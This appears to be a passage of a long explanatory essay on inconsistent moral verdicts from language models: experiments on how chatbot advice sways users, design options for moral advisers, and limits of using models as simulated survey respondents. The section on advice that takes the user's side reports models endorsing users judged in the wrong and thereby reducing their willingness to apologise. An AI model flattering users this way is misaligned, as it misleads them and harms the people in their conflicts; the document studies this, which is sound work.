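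Researchers should counterbalance known biases where the design allows it, at a minimum by using both orders of the options and both polarities of the question. Where the design doesn't allow it, they should name the bias and its probable direction when they report the average. Omission bias is an example for anyone who thinks that reversing the default changes the case. In the deer example, the researchers would report 40% and add that any omission bias would have made this figure too low.

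Studies should report the spread alongside the mean, most simply by publishing the rate for each variant, so that readers can reweight the pool themselves. "57% (14%, 14%, 100%, 99%)" takes up little more room than "57%" and helps keep readers from concluding that GPT-4o slightly favours pulling the lever. If the rates fall on both sides of 50%, the majority verdict depends on the pool of variants, so it is more accurate to report that the verdict is unstable.

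Finally, the purpose has to call for an average. A researcher comparing how cautious two models generally are has good reason to average, because the question is about behaviour over many wordings. But a person who asks for advice gets one answer to one wording. If the model supports acting 80% of the time when people describe their situation one way and 40% when they describe it another way, the average of 60% doesn't describe the advice either group gets. Publishing that average in a test report doesn't change what users are told, but a company could bring each user's answer closer to the average by having its software put the question to the model in several wordings before replying.

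## Taking moral advice from a model with unstable verdicts

People who ask a chatbot about a moral problem usually phrase the question one way and read one answer. The harm an unstable verdict can do them depends on how much that answer changes their minds, which several experiments have measured.

### Opposite advice on the trolley problem

Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl ran the first experiment three weeks after the release of ChatGPT in 2022 and reported it in *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (2023). They asked the chatbot in several wordings whether it is right to sacrifice one life to save five. Sometimes the chatbot argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against it. The researchers kept three answers on each side and showed each participant one of them, along with either the lever or the footbridge version of the trolley problem. They told some participants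 that the advice came from a chatbot and others that it came from a moral adviser.

In both dilemmas, people who read an argument for the sacrifice were more likely to call it right than people who read an argument against it. In the footbridge dilemma, the advice reversed the majority's judgment. Knowing that the advice came from a chatbot made no statistically significant difference, though in the footbridge dilemma the effect narrowly missed significance.

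Afterwards, 80% said they would have made the same judgment without the advice. People seem to have misjudged its influence, because the judgments they said they would have made without it still differed in the direction of the advice they had read. If they had assessed the influence correctly, those judgments would have been much the same whichever advice they saw. The 80% figure alone doesn't show that anybody was mistaken, since it would be right if the advice had changed one judgment in five.

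Krügel and colleagues recruited 1,851 US residents but analysed only the 767 who could later identify both the adviser and the side it had taken, according to an earlier version of the paper, *The moral authority of ChatGPT* (2023). People who skim the advice are less likely to pass that check and also less likely to change their minds, so the advice probably had a smaller effect across all 1,851.

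Later studies found a similar influence. In *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, Ikeda (2024) ran two studies with 1,925 people in total. ChatGPT's advice had about as much effect as an expert's, though it did not affect every kind of decision. In *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026), a study of 6,896 people in 12 countries, participants trusted human advisers more than AI ones but still tended to move towards the AI's advice.

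### Whether the reasons persuade

In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes and colleagues used everyday conflicts rather than rare dilemmas such as whether to push a stranger off a bridge. One conflict was whether to keep a promise to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200 after learning that it would fetch $300 online. GPT-4o wrote four sentences of advice in favour of the generous option and four in favour of the selfish one. Participants then marked what should be done on a 100-point scale.

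In the first of three studies, which had 189 participants, those who read the selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish than those who read the generous advice. Some participants believed a philosopher with a doctorate had written the advice, and others believed ChatGPT had. They rated the philosopher as more reliable, but the philosopher's advice was no more persuasive.

In the second study, 490 people first answered several dilemmas themselves and then tried a chatbot that gave either useful or ridiculous advice. The ridiculous version recommended daily interpretive dance to a participant whose teammates weren't pulling their weight, and participants rated its advice 71 points lower than the useful version's. Each chatbot then presented GPT-4o's advice about the laptop or a used car. The two chatbots were about equally persuasive, and selfish advice from either one moved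 people's earlier answers by about 18 points. Landes and colleagues had chosen these two dilemmas because the advice about them had persuaded people in the first study, so moral advice in general may move people less.

The third study, with 663 people, tested whether the reasons given for advice made it more persuasive. Everyone received a selfish recommendation. For one group it came with good reasons, for another with only a neutral restatement of the dilemma, and for a third with absurd reasons, including a prediction by fortune-telling squirrels. Advice with good reasons was no more persuasive than advice with none. Across those two groups, the average answer moved from 25.3 to 16.9 on a scale from −50 (selfish) to 50 (generous). The effect size, partial eta squared, was 0.13, which means that the change accounted for 13% of the variation that other factors in the analysis didn't explain.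 The absurd reasons moved answers 7 points away from the advice, a result that Landes and colleagues had not predicted and treat with caution.

They conclude that people defer to each piece of advice as long as it seems good enough. But the evidence that people ignore good reasons is weaker than the evidence that they reject absurd ones. The recommendation without reasons moved answers by 6.9 points, which implies a shift of about 10 for the one with good reasons. The study couldn't distinguish the difference between the two from chance, but it can't rule out a small effect of reasons. The reasons may also have added little because the benefit of an extra $100 is obvious without them.

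Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl reached the same result in *Justification optional* (2026), with 1,269 people and a life-and-death dilemma. Participants did not accept advice more readily when it included reasons, whether they thought it came from a chatbot or a human. Krügel and colleagues suggest that any advice may offer people an easy way out of a dilemma.

### Advice that takes the user's side

If people accept advice this readily, it matters a great deal whose side it takes. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 2,000 posts from "Am I the Asshole?" in which the forum had voted that the poster was in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases.

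They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people, comparing replies that endorsed the user's conduct with replies that criticised it. In two of the experiments, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of four conflicts. In the third, 800 people discussed a quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. On a seven-point scale, the endorsing replies raised people's sense of being in the right by 2.0, 1.5 and 1.0 points in the three experiments, and lowered their willingness to apologise or repair the relationship by 1.5, 1.0 and 0.5 points. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an endorsement.

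The experiments suggest how a changed verdict can affect a user, though they didn't test instability. An unstable model might endorse a user's conduct under one wording and criticise it under another, so the wording could determine whether that person apologises. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral condition, so they can't say whether endorsement raised people's confidence or criticism lowered it. But only the difference between the two matters for a user whose wording determines which one they get.

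Users are unlikely to detect the problem. They trusted the endorsing replies more and were 13% more willing to return to the chatbot that gave them. They also can't correct for it by assuming that a model's verdicts always favor them, because in the tea case three models' verdicts shifted against the narrator when he or she sounded sure of being right.

### Good advice that sounds settled

Users may not be able to recognise an unreliable verdict by the quality of the answer. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026) compared GPT-4's advice on 20 dilemmas from the *New York Times* column The Ethicist with that of the column's writer, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. In a pilot study, 187 people, including academics and clergy, found the two advisers about equally useful and preferred GPT-4's advice in 57% of direct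 comparisons.

In the main study of 642 people, participants who had read no advice wanted to hear from an AI in 27.4% of cases. Those who read both pieces of advice preferred the AI's in 46.8% of cases when the sources were shown and 53.7% when they were not. Part of the increase may be because the groups answered different questions. The first group said which source they would prefer, while the others said which advice was more useful.

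Advice can be useful without being correct, and the participants couldn't see what GPT-4 would have said about a reworded letter. According to Penn Today's *Would you trust AI for ethical advice?*, Appiah attributed the results to the AI being persuasive and having found a "cultural average".

A firm answer is also a poor guide to reliability. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) asked eight models from 2024 and 2025 to choose which of two patients should receive a kidney. The patients differed in age, drinking habits or number of dependants. Across 14 such choices, 17.3% of people's answers went against the majority, compared with 0.2% to 6.2% for each model. When flipping a coin was also an option, people chose it far more often than the models did.

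The first comparison is not quite fair, because it compares disagreement between people with variation within one model, and one person might also give the same answer 60 times. The coin result doesn't have this problem, but it doesn't prove that people recognise close cases better. In Penn State's *Who gets the kidney?* (Fetzer, 2026), Hosseini suggested that people may be indecisive because they don't want to accept responsibility. Whatever people's motives, a user can't take a model's firm answer as evidence that the question was easy.

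### The argument that inconsistency disqualifies an adviser

These findings support an argument against taking moral advice from such models at all. Deferring to an adviser makes sense only if the adviser's verdict is evidence about what is right. If the verdict depends on how the question is worded, it is partly evidence about the wording. A user who sees only one wording can't tell whether another would have changed the verdict, and the answer will sound equally confident either way. The user therefore has no good reason to defer, although the experiments suggest that many people do.

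The argument is right that inconsistency limits how good an adviser can be, and the limit is easy to calculate. If two wordings describe the same case and the model gives different verdicts, at most one of them is correct. Suppose it does this in 24% of cases, the average flip rate that van Nuenen and Sachdeva found for changes in point of view. Even if every other verdict is correct, the model's average accuracy over the two wordings can't exceed 76% + 12% = 88%. (The limit would be higher if some of the flips were justified or both verdicts were acceptable.)

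However, an adviser that is right 88% of the time would be a good one. The flip rate doesn't show that the model comes near this limit, or that its advice is worthless. To disqualify the model, the argument has to show that users can't benefit from such advice, and they might benefit in several ways.

### Whether the model beats the user's own judgment

A user who ignores the chatbot still has to decide. People's own moral judgments also shift with wording, and someone in the middle of a quarrel is a poor judge of it. If the tea narrator would be right 60% of the time without help and the model is right 75% of the time, the narrator does better by deferring to it, even if wording causes all of the model's errors.

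But the narrator cannot know those percentages. Many moral questions have no agreed answer to check advice against, and people seem to make little use of an adviser's record even when they know it. In the second study by Landes and colleagues, participants had just watched a chatbot recommend potted plants as a way to deal with lazy teammates, yet they followed its next piece of advice, which was sensible.

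The model's errors may also overlap with the user's, because the user chooses the wording. Someone who feels blameless will probably describe a quarrel in a way that makes them look blameless. If the verdict follows that slant, the model is only as accurate as the user. It may do harm, because the user will mistake their own view, repeated back, for a second opinion. Tennant and colleagues found that leading models moved only slightly, on average, towards an opinion the user stated outright. But a user can also slant a story by choosing which facts to mention, and this is harder for a model to discount.

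This defence of the adviser therefore works best for cases in which the verdict doesn't depend on how the user tells the story.

### Whether users can find the stable cases

A user can look for those cases by asking the question in several wordings, and rely on the verdict only if the answers agree. Suppose that in 25 cases out of 100 the verdict for each new wording is like a coin toss, and that in the other 75 it never changes. Two wordings will agree in all 75 stable cases and in about half of the unstable ones. A user who gets two matching answers therefore has a 14% chance (12.5 / 87.5) of having an unstable case. With four matching answers, the chance falls to 4%.

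A model's answers to different wordings of a question aren't independent. If the model leans towards the word "no", four versions of "Should I report it?" may all get the same answer for that reason alone, so the wordings have to differ in ways that would expose a likely bias. Matching answers could also all be wrong.

A more serious difficulty is that verdicts tend to be least stable in hard cases, which are the ones people want advice on. A user who relied only on stable verdicts would mostly get help with questions they could have answered alone.

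But some questions are hard only for the person asking. The Reddit posters in Cheng and colleagues' sample did not know whether they were in the wrong, although outsiders had little doubt. An adviser that reliably gave the outsiders' verdict would be valuable to such people, but the models tested gave it only about half the time.

### Whether users can rely on the reasons instead

Some philosophers think that people shouldn't defer on moral questions even to a reliable adviser, in a debate that Landes and colleagues summarise. Most people would find it odd to believe that eating meat is wrong solely because a friend, a priest or an ethics professor said so. Alison Hills and Robert Howell both argue that such deference limits a person's moral growth. Hills stresses the loss of moral understanding. Howell adds, in his 2014 paper on "Google morals", that relying on another's verdict is inauthentic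 and no sign of virtue. Others, including Savulescu and Maslen, put more weight on whether people make better decisions.

If Hills and Howell are right, people should not defer even to a perfectly consistent chatbot. Their view also suggests a defence of an inconsistent one, because a user can ignore its verdict and judge its reasons. *Rage against the authority machines* gives the example of two biologists with a running joke. Whenever they meet, one tells the other that the statistics in their new paper are a mess. One day the joke prompts one of them, Sonja, to think back over her draft, and she realises she did make a mistake. Her colleague knew nothing about it, but that doesn't matter, because Sonja found the error herself.

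Sonja can check her whole analysis, but a person who reads one chatbot answer sees only the reasons that support its verdict. An answer that clears the tea narrator might mention that caffeine had often made the girlfriend ill, and that the narrator asked her rather than forbidding anything. An answer that blames the narrator might mention that the girlfriend is an adult who had already decided, and that she now doubts she could talk about her anxiety. All four points are fair, but a narrator who reads only two of them can weigh them perfectly and still reach the wrong conclusion, because the wording of the question determined which two they saw.

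Good reasons are also weak evidence for a verdict if a model can supply them for either side. GPT-4o wrote four plausible sentences for keeping the promise to the uncle and four for breaking it. A user who receives one of these sets learns only that there are reasons for that option, as there are for the other.

In practice, people may not weigh the reasons at all. Participants in Landes and colleagues' third study rejected advice that cited fortune-telling squirrels, but a modern chatbot almost never makes such obvious mistakes. Its reasons for an unstable verdict will normally be plausible enough for people to accept. Cheng and colleagues also found that endorsing replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider their perspective, which is the side of a quarrel a user is most likely to have overlooked.

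Judging the reasons is therefore a good defence for a user who has collected them on both sides. Because the verdicts are unstable, rewording a question sometimes brings out the opposite case, but asking for that case directly is simpler. The German research institute bidt, which funded the 2023 trolley experiment, suggests that users ask for further arguments or views before they decide.

### Advisers that ask questions

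Lara and Deckers proposed in 2020 that an artificial adviser should behave like Socrates, questioning its users instead of telling them what to do. In *Rage against the authority machines*, Landes and colleagues favour this design because it makes people exercise their own moral judgment. They worry that people who rely on an adviser's verdicts will lose that skill, much as drivers who always follow a GPS lose their sense of direction.

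A Socratic adviser gives no verdict that could flip, but it still has to choose its questions. Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, doubts that either Socrates or an AI version of him could do so without relying on any values. The questions "How often has caffeine made her ill?" and "Had she already made up her mind?" steer the tea narrator towards opposite conclusions. If the wording of the post affects which question comes first, the instability remains but is harder to see. A tester could look for this by comparing the questions the adviser asks about several versions of a post.

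Lang prefers an adviser that reasons together with the user, with more authority than a flatterer but less than a judge who decides for them. It would form a picture of who the user is and who they want to be, and point out where the two differ. If the tea narrator had once said they wanted to stop managing their girlfriend's choices, the adviser could remind them of it.

This would remove one cause of instability, because the adviser would no longer have to guess the user's principles again from each wording. But when the narrator writes "I don't think I did anything wrong here", the adviser would now have to decide whether the narrator has reconsidered their principles or failed to live up to them. Lang calls this the Anchoring Problem and thinks discussion with the user can solve it. The instability would return if the model interpreted such remarks differently from one wording to the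 next.

Lang adds that when two options are on a par, an adviser can still help the user see that they are facing a hard choice. Ordinary chatbots can help with this too, if the user asks more than once.

### What a user can do

The tea narrator can ask the question in both polarities and from both sides of the quarrel:

| Who seems to be asking | Question | Answer that clears the narrator |
|---|---|---|
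| The narrator | "Was it wrong of me to question her about the tea?" | No |
| The narrator | "Was it all right for me to question her about the tea?" | Yes |
| The girlfriend | "Was it wrong of my partner to question me about the tea?" | No |
| The girlfriend | "Was it all right for my partner to question me about the tea?" | Yes |

Each question should go into a new conversation, with any memory feature switched off, because a model with access to its previous answer may repeat it. All four versions should contain the same facts and leave out remarks such as "I don't think I did anything wrong".

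If all four answers clear the narrator, or all four blame them, the verdict has passed the most obvious tests. If the model answers "no" every time, it has cleared the narrator twice and blamed them twice, so the narrator has learned only that it tends to say "no". If it clears the narrator when the narrator asks and blames them when the girlfriend asks, it is probably siding with whoever asks. Ordinary caution about one-sided stories can't explain that pattern, because such caution would make the model harder on the person telling the story.

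If the four answers split in any other way, the narrator can list the reasons from all of them and cross out any that depend on the question's wording. If good reasons remain on both sides, the case is probably close. If one side's reasons are irrelevant or false, the model was unreliable, and the remaining reasons may settle the matter. It also helps to ask whether each reason would still seem important if the girlfriend had questioned the narrator's drink.

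The narrator can still use a split verdict to decide what to do, because one mistake may do more harm than the other. An unnecessary apology for fussing over a cup of tea would do little harm, but failing to apologise when she is hurt could make her less willing to talk about her anxiety next time. If the narrator thinks the two verdicts are about equally likely to be right, apologising is the better choice. For a decision that would be hard to undo, such as ending the relationship, a split is a reason to wait and talk to other people.

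The narrator should also decide in advance how many times to ask. Suppose a model clears the narrator in 30% of its answers, independently each time. A narrator who asks up to four times and stops at the first favorable answer has a 76% chance of getting one.

This method is limited because the narrator writes both sides of the story. The girlfriend may remember that the narrator asked three times, or that the same thing happened last week. Rewording the story will not reveal this, but the narrator could find out by asking her.

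None of the experiments described here gave people opposite verdicts from one model on the same problem, so nobody has shown that people who follow this procedure judge better. Some might ignore the answers they dislike. But they at least learn that another answer exists, which a single reply wouldn't have shown them.

### What a designer can do

Most users will never ask the same question four times, but a company can have its software send the question to the model in several wordings before replying. The company then has to decide whether to return the majority verdict or show the user that the answers were split.

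Using the majority verdict is reasonable when the variants are really versions of the same question, the pool balances known biases, and the result is lopsided. Suppose the software uses 12 variants. If each verdict were an independent coin toss, a split of 11–1 or wider would occur only 0.6% of the time, whereas a split of 7–5 or 6–6 would occur 61% of the time. An 11–1 result is therefore good evidence that the model leans one way, but a 7–5 result is not. Since real variants are correlated, a designer should require a wider margin than this calculation suggests.

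The software should not show users every split. If 11 of 12 variants yield the verdict that a user was wrong to read a partner's private messages, it should give that verdict and perhaps mention the best point against it. A reply that gave both sides equal space would make a fairly clear case look open. It would also give the user an excuse, and the experiments by Cheng and colleagues suggest that some users would take it.

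When the result is close, a single verdict would hide that a slightly different question could have produced the opposite advice. The software should then present the main reasons on each side and explain what the disagreement depends on. It could tell the tea narrator that asking once was considerate, given how caffeine had affected her, that nudging her after she had decided put pressure on her, and that people may reasonably weigh these differently. It should leave out an overall recommendation, because people tend to follow one whether or not the reasons support it. It should also leave out the vote count, because a user could easily mistake "seven out of twelve prompts" for a 58% chance of being guilty.

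High stakes are a reason to show the split even when it is lopsided. Someone deciding whether to report a brother to the police should see the strongest objection to the majority verdict, even if only one variant in 12 produced it.

If the split follows the form of the question, however, the designer shouldn't present it as a moral disagreement. When a model answers "no" both to whether an act is acceptable and to whether it is unacceptable, its answers don't represent two moral opinions. The software should say that it couldn't reach a reliable verdict, or offer considerations without a verdict.

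For now, comparing a model's answers to several wordings is a more direct way to find unstable verdicts than training the model to say when it is unsure, though the trained model would need only one query. Dickerson and colleagues tried similar training, fine-tuning four open-weight models on 3,960 decisions made by 132 people, some of whom had chosen to flip a coin. The models learned to choose the coin too, but more than 60% of their coin flips were on choices where the person had made a decision, and they missed more than 75% of the choices where the person had flipped.

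A general warning that the advice comes from an AI is unlikely to be enough, since people in several of these experiments knew that and followed the advice anyway. A warning that the model gave both answers to the user's question might work better, but none of these experiments tested one.

Companies also have a commercial reason to prefer a single confident verdict. In four of the 20 dilemmas that Meincke and colleagues used, people liked the AI's advice less once they had read it, apparently because Appiah told the letter writer clearly what to do and the AI's advice was more abstract. An accurate report that the case is close may disappoint users who want a way out of a dilemma just as much.

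## Using model answers in place of human answers in moral psychology

Simulated respondents have to answer as people would, including where people are biased, confused or divided. Dillion and colleagues provided the best-known evidence that a model can do this. They found a correlation of 0.95 between GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 scenarios and people's average ratings, after showing the model 16 other rated scenarios as examples. They also checked that it had not memorised the 464. In one set of scenarios they could compare groups of people, and the correlation stayed above 0.93 across genders and age groups. They suggested that moral judgments may be especially easy to predict because they depend heavily on features that are obvious from a description, such as whether someone acted on purpose or harmed a vulnerable victim.

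Models can also predict the results of some experiments. Hewitt and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate 70 survey experiments on representative US samples. Its estimates of 476 treatment effects correlated at 0.85 with the real effects, as Cummins (2025) reports in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*.

### What a correlation of averages leaves out

Dillion and colleagues correlate the average human rating of each scenario with the model's rating. If half of the participants rate an act at +3 and the other half at −3, the average is 0, so a model that rates the act at 0 matches it perfectly, although no participant gave that answer. The correlation therefore doesn't measure how much people disagree or whether a model can predict any individual's view.

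A correlation also doesn't measure the level of the ratings. It would be 1 even if a model's rating were always one point above the human average. Matthew Grizzard and colleagues compared two OpenAI models' ratings of 60 situations with ratings from 940 people. According to Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026), the correlations were high, but the models' ratings differed clearly from people's in 52 of the 60 situations. The models tended to rate good and neutral acts as better than people did, and bad acts as worse.

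One model used only 9 different scores and the other used 16, while the human ratings took 57 different values. Some of this difference is expected, because an average over many people can take far more values than a single rating. But using so few scores also meant that a model gave identical scores to situations that people judged very differently.

A high correlation is easy to reach when the scenarios are a mixture of clearly good and clearly bad acts. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, retested 30 of Dillion and colleagues' scenarios. People rated 16 of them as clearly good, such as rescuing an injured kitten from a tree, and 14 as clearly bad, such as shaking a crying baby. Scoring every good act +1 and every bad act −1 gives a correlation of 0.99 with the average human ratings published in the paper. So a model could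 reach 0.99 on these scenarios without distinguishing a minor wrong from a terrible one. The full set of 464 scenarios may contain more acts in between, on which this simple rule would do worse.

Moral psychologists often study cases where intuitions conflict, and Dillion and colleagues expected models to do worse on those. In their data, people condemned coaches who rooted for the opposing team, but GPT-3.5 did not. It also judged killing enemies in war more harshly than people did.

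### Thirty scenarios with a few words changed

Schröder and colleagues tested whether models respond to a scenario's meaning or to its resemblance to familiar text. They rewrote each of the 30 scenarios so that most of the words stayed the same but the meaning changed, sometimes by altering a single letter. They asked 374 people in the United States to rate either the original or the rewritten scenarios from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). They warned participants that strange wording was not an error, and gave four models the same warning. Each model also saw some rated examples and answered each query ten times.

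| What changed in the scenario | People's average | GPT-4o-mini's average |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard to "shame him" → "shave him" | −2.94 → +0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
| Setting traps to kill "stray cats" → "rats" | −2.78 → +1.24 | −3.96 → −1.59 |
| Campaigning to release "wrongfully" → "rightfully" convicted prisoners | +2.60 → −1.35 | +3.86 → +3.81 |
| Finding a briefcase and trying to locate "its owner" → "its key" | +3.36 → −0.47 | +3.64 → +3.74 |

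On the original scenarios, every model's ratings had a correlation of at least 0.97 with people's. On the rewritten ones, the correlations fell to between 0.46 and 0.64. People's average rating changed by 2.20 points per scenario, while GPT-4o-mini's changed by 0.42, GPT-3.5's by 0.75 and Llama 3.1's by 1.18. Centaur, a version of Llama trained on about 10 million human responses from psychology experiments, did little better, at 1.25.

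If a rating above zero counts as approval and one below zero as disapproval, people's average verdict reversed in eight of the 30 pairs and GPT-4o-mini's reversed in none. The model therefore failed as a stand-in for people in those eight pairs, although a developer who looked only at flip rates would call it perfectly stable.

People's ratings may have changed partly because the rewritten scenarios confused them. One involves closing an elevator door on an "elderly mosquito", and another involves a man who stops his wife from "leaving earth". Someone who can't make sense of a question may choose the middle of the scale. People also disagreed more about the rewritten scenarios, with an average standard deviation of 2.2 points, compared with 1.6 for the originals. But the four pairs in the table make sense, and the models still missed most of the change in people's ratings for three of them.

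The models in the study are from 2023 and 2024, and a current model may well distinguish "shame" from "shave". A researcher can't settle that with these 30 pairs alone, since they are now public and may be in newer models' training data. Schröder and colleagues make an argument that also applies to newer models. A model should do best on text that resembles its training data, but researchers run a study because nobody yet knows how people will respond.

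A model standing in for people can also fail by changing its answers too much, as the models that leaned towards "no" did in Cheung and colleagues' study. In both cases, the error is the difference between the model's shift and the human shift. In the beard scenario, people's answers moved by +3.42 and GPT-4o-mini's by +0.08, so the model's error was 3.34 points. If reversing the options moved people's answers by 0.1 points and a model's by 2, the error would be 1.9 points. A fair test needs some pairs in which the meaning changes and some in which it doesn't.

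### Sixty percent of answers and sixty percent of people

Suppose a researcher puts one case to a model in ten wordings, runs each wording ten times, and gets 60 answers of "permissible" out of 100. This result does not justify concluding that about 60% of people would call the act permissible. The model's answers vary with the wording and the software's random draws, while people disagree because they have different values, experiences and religions, and weigh the same facts differently. There is no reason to expect these two kinds of variation to be the same size.

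Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2023), in *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model*, treated each run of GPT-3.5 as a separate participant. They took 14 studies from Many Labs 2, a project in which psychologists had repeated well-known experiments with thousands of participants, and ran each one about 1,000 times at temperature 1. In six of the studies, they couldn't do the planned analysis because at least 99% of the runs gave the same answer to a key question. In the footbridge dilemma, GPT-3.5 answered in all 1,030 runs that pushing the man was impermissible, whereas 17% of the 6,842 human participants called it permissible.

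In another of the studies, Park and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to state its political orientation. It chose "strongly conservative", the last option on the list, in 99.6% of runs. When they reversed the order of the options, it chose "strongly liberal", which was now last, in 99.3% of runs.

Counterbalancing would turn this into a plausible-looking sample that is half liberal and half conservative, with almost no moderates. In Many Labs 2, 38% of participants were liberal, 39% moderate and 23% conservative.

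Extending the formula for a model's verdict to people shows why more prompt variants don't help. When person *i* rates a scenario, the rating is

*y* = μ + *a_i* + *w* + *e*

Here μ is the average over everyone, *a_i* is how far this person's view lies from that average, and *w* and *e* are again the wording effect and the noise. For a single model, the rating is

*y* = *m* + *w* + *e*

where *m* combines the central tendency and the directional bias. The model's wording effects and noise also need not be the same size as people's. The formula for the model has no *a_i*, because there is only one respondent. Collecting more answers gives a better estimate of *m*, but it can't reveal how widely people's views are spread.

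Averaging across wordings can still improve an estimate of the human mean. Suppose people's average rating of an act is −1.0, and a model gives −2.4, −0.2, −1.6 and −0.6 under four wordings. A single wording is off by 0.8 points on average, while the mean of all four, −1.2, is off by 0.2. This works because the model's average is close to people's. If the model's average were −3, averaging would move the estimate toward −3.

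The same averaging makes the simulated people more alike. If a researcher creates 200 simulated respondents and gives each one the average of 20 randomly chosen wordings, the spread due to wording and noise falls to 22% (1/√20) of its original size. Using one wording per respondent keeps the spread, but its size depends on the temperature and the pool of wordings. A researcher could adjust both to match the spread in a human survey on one scenario, but the same settings would be wrong for scenarios on which people disagree more or less.

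A model that matches the share of people who answer "yes" to a single yes-or-no question has reproduced the whole distribution of answers. With two questions, matching each share is no longer enough. Suppose 60% of people think it is permissible to push the man and 60% think it is permissible to lie to a dying friend. The share who accept both could be anywhere from 20% to 60%, depending on how much the two groups overlap. If a researcher asks a model each question separately, always with the same prompts, and the model matches both 60% shares, random draws will accept both about 36% of the time, whatever the true share is.

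### Adding personas

Researchers usually try to make a model's answers vary as people's do by giving it a persona, a description of someone to imitate. Park and colleagues tried this with the footbridge case, telling GPT-3.5 to answer as people with random combinations of characteristics, such as a black 50-year-old Christian woman with an advanced degree. In all 982 runs, the model still answered that pushing the man was impermissible.

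Newer models respond more to personas. *Plausible but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026) tested 37 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, against a survey of 263 Lithuanian employees. The survey was about work, not morality, but it allows a much more detailed comparison than most moral studies. The models received profiles of 100 real respondents, giving their age, job and workplace, and answered the same 68 questions.

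When Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė switched a persona between manager and non-manager, the models' answers shifted by an average of 0.49 human standard deviations. The average difference between real managers and other employees was 0.46. Changing the persona's education also shifted answers by roughly the difference found among real people. Changing gender shifted them by only 0.06, and gender made no detectable difference among real people.

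A simulation can get group differences right and still miss most of the spread of opinion, because most disagreement is between people in the same group. A third of the employees were managers, so a difference of 0.46 standard deviations between managers and non-managers explains only about 4.5% of the variation in answers. A simulation that gave every manager the correct manager average and everyone else the correct non-manager average would have only 21% of the human standard deviation. The rest of the spread would have to come from finer details of the persona, or from random draws that don't correspond to any person.

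The models' answers varied less than the human answers. For the median model, the standard deviation of answers to a question was 55% of the human figure on a work performance questionnaire and 47% on one about engagement. A simple classifier could distinguish every model's answers from real ones almost perfectly. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė also scored each set of answers from 0 to 1 for overall resemblance to the human data. The best model scored 0.81. A statistical formula fitted to the answers of the other 163 employees, without a language model, scored 0.82, and the real answers of the 100 people scored 0.89.

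When Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė averaged all 37 models' answers for each persona, the combined answers scored 0.56, worse than every individual model. Averaging had removed much of the variation between respondents but kept the errors that the models shared.

Repeating the survey would not have revealed that the models' answers differed from people's. The researchers ran 31 of the models 20 times on the same 30 personas and found a median reliability of 0.87, compared with a published figure of 0.78 for people who take such a survey twice. Most of these models were at least as consistent as a person.

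Telling a model to imitate people may make its answers less varied. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026), researchers gave several models 1,310 questionnaire items. When the prompt told the models to simulate humans, the typical variance of their answers was about 61% lower than under a neutral prompt. The prompts also differed in other ways, so the instruction may not be the cause.

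Personas seem most useful where opinion is divided. *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models with personas predicted answers better on questions where people disagreed than on questions where they agreed. Models without personas did better on questions where people agreed. A researcher without human data may not know whether people disagree about a new moral scenario.

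### 252 ways to simulate the same survey

A researcher who simulates respondents must choose a model, a temperature, how much to tell the model about each person, and whether to ask the questions together or separately. Cummins tested 252 combinations of these choices on two questionnaires that 85 people had completed. One measured belief in a just world, the view that people generally get what they deserve. The other asked about gut feelings towards African Americans and European Americans.

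Among the 85 people, scores on the two questionnaires had a correlation of 0.26. The simulated correlations ranged from −0.40 to 0.78. The closest to the human result was 0.24, from GPT-3.5 at temperature 1 with detailed personas. Changing only the temperature gave correlations of 0.17 at temperature 0, 0.00 at 0.5 and −0.18 at 1.5. A researcher could therefore have reported a positive relationship, a negative one or none, and defended the settings each time.

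The average over all the combinations was 0.21, which is close to the human figure. This is only weak evidence for averaging, because the human figure is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.05 to 0.45. When Cummins split the 85 people into two halves, the correlations in the halves typically differed by 0.24, while the simulations typically differed from the human figure by 0.26. The study therefore doesn't show that a simulation is worse than a survey of about 40 people. The simulated result did depend heavily on the settings, and random draws can't explain all of that variation, because the combinations at temperature zero covered the same range.

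Cummins then reanalysed a well-known study in which Argyle and colleagues used GPT-3 to predict missing answers in a survey about the 2016 US election. The measure was how well the simulated data reproduced the human pattern of associations, such as how closely ideology goes with party or church attendance with vote. Argyle and colleagues' own simulation had a correlation of 0.72 with the human pattern. Cummins tried 66 combinations of settings on 500 of the respondents, and 53 gave usable results. Their correlations with the human pattern ranged from 0.23 to 0.84, with a median of 0.58. A few correlations came from very small numbers of complete responses, but among those based on at least 100, the range was still 0.23 to 0.78.

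Researchers cannot safely rely on the combination that worked best in an earlier study. GPT-3.5 at temperature 1.5 with full personal information did best on the election survey, but it estimated the relationship between the two questionnaires less accurately than nearly three quarters of the other combinations. Even within the first study, combinations that ranked individuals more accurately on belief in a just world tended to estimate this relationship less accurately.

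Small changes to an instruction may matter less than these larger choices. In *LLMs as survey respondents* (2026), models received half of each person's answers and had to predict the rest. Different ways of telling the model to be a consistent respondent made little difference to its agreement with 100 participants. Having half of a person's real answers in the prompt leaves the model much less to guess.

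### Piloting materials

Unstable verdicts matter least when researchers use a model to try out scenarios before a study, because real participants will answer the final version. If the model's verdict flips between two paraphrases, the researchers can reread them for an ambiguity, and a false alarm wastes only a few minutes.

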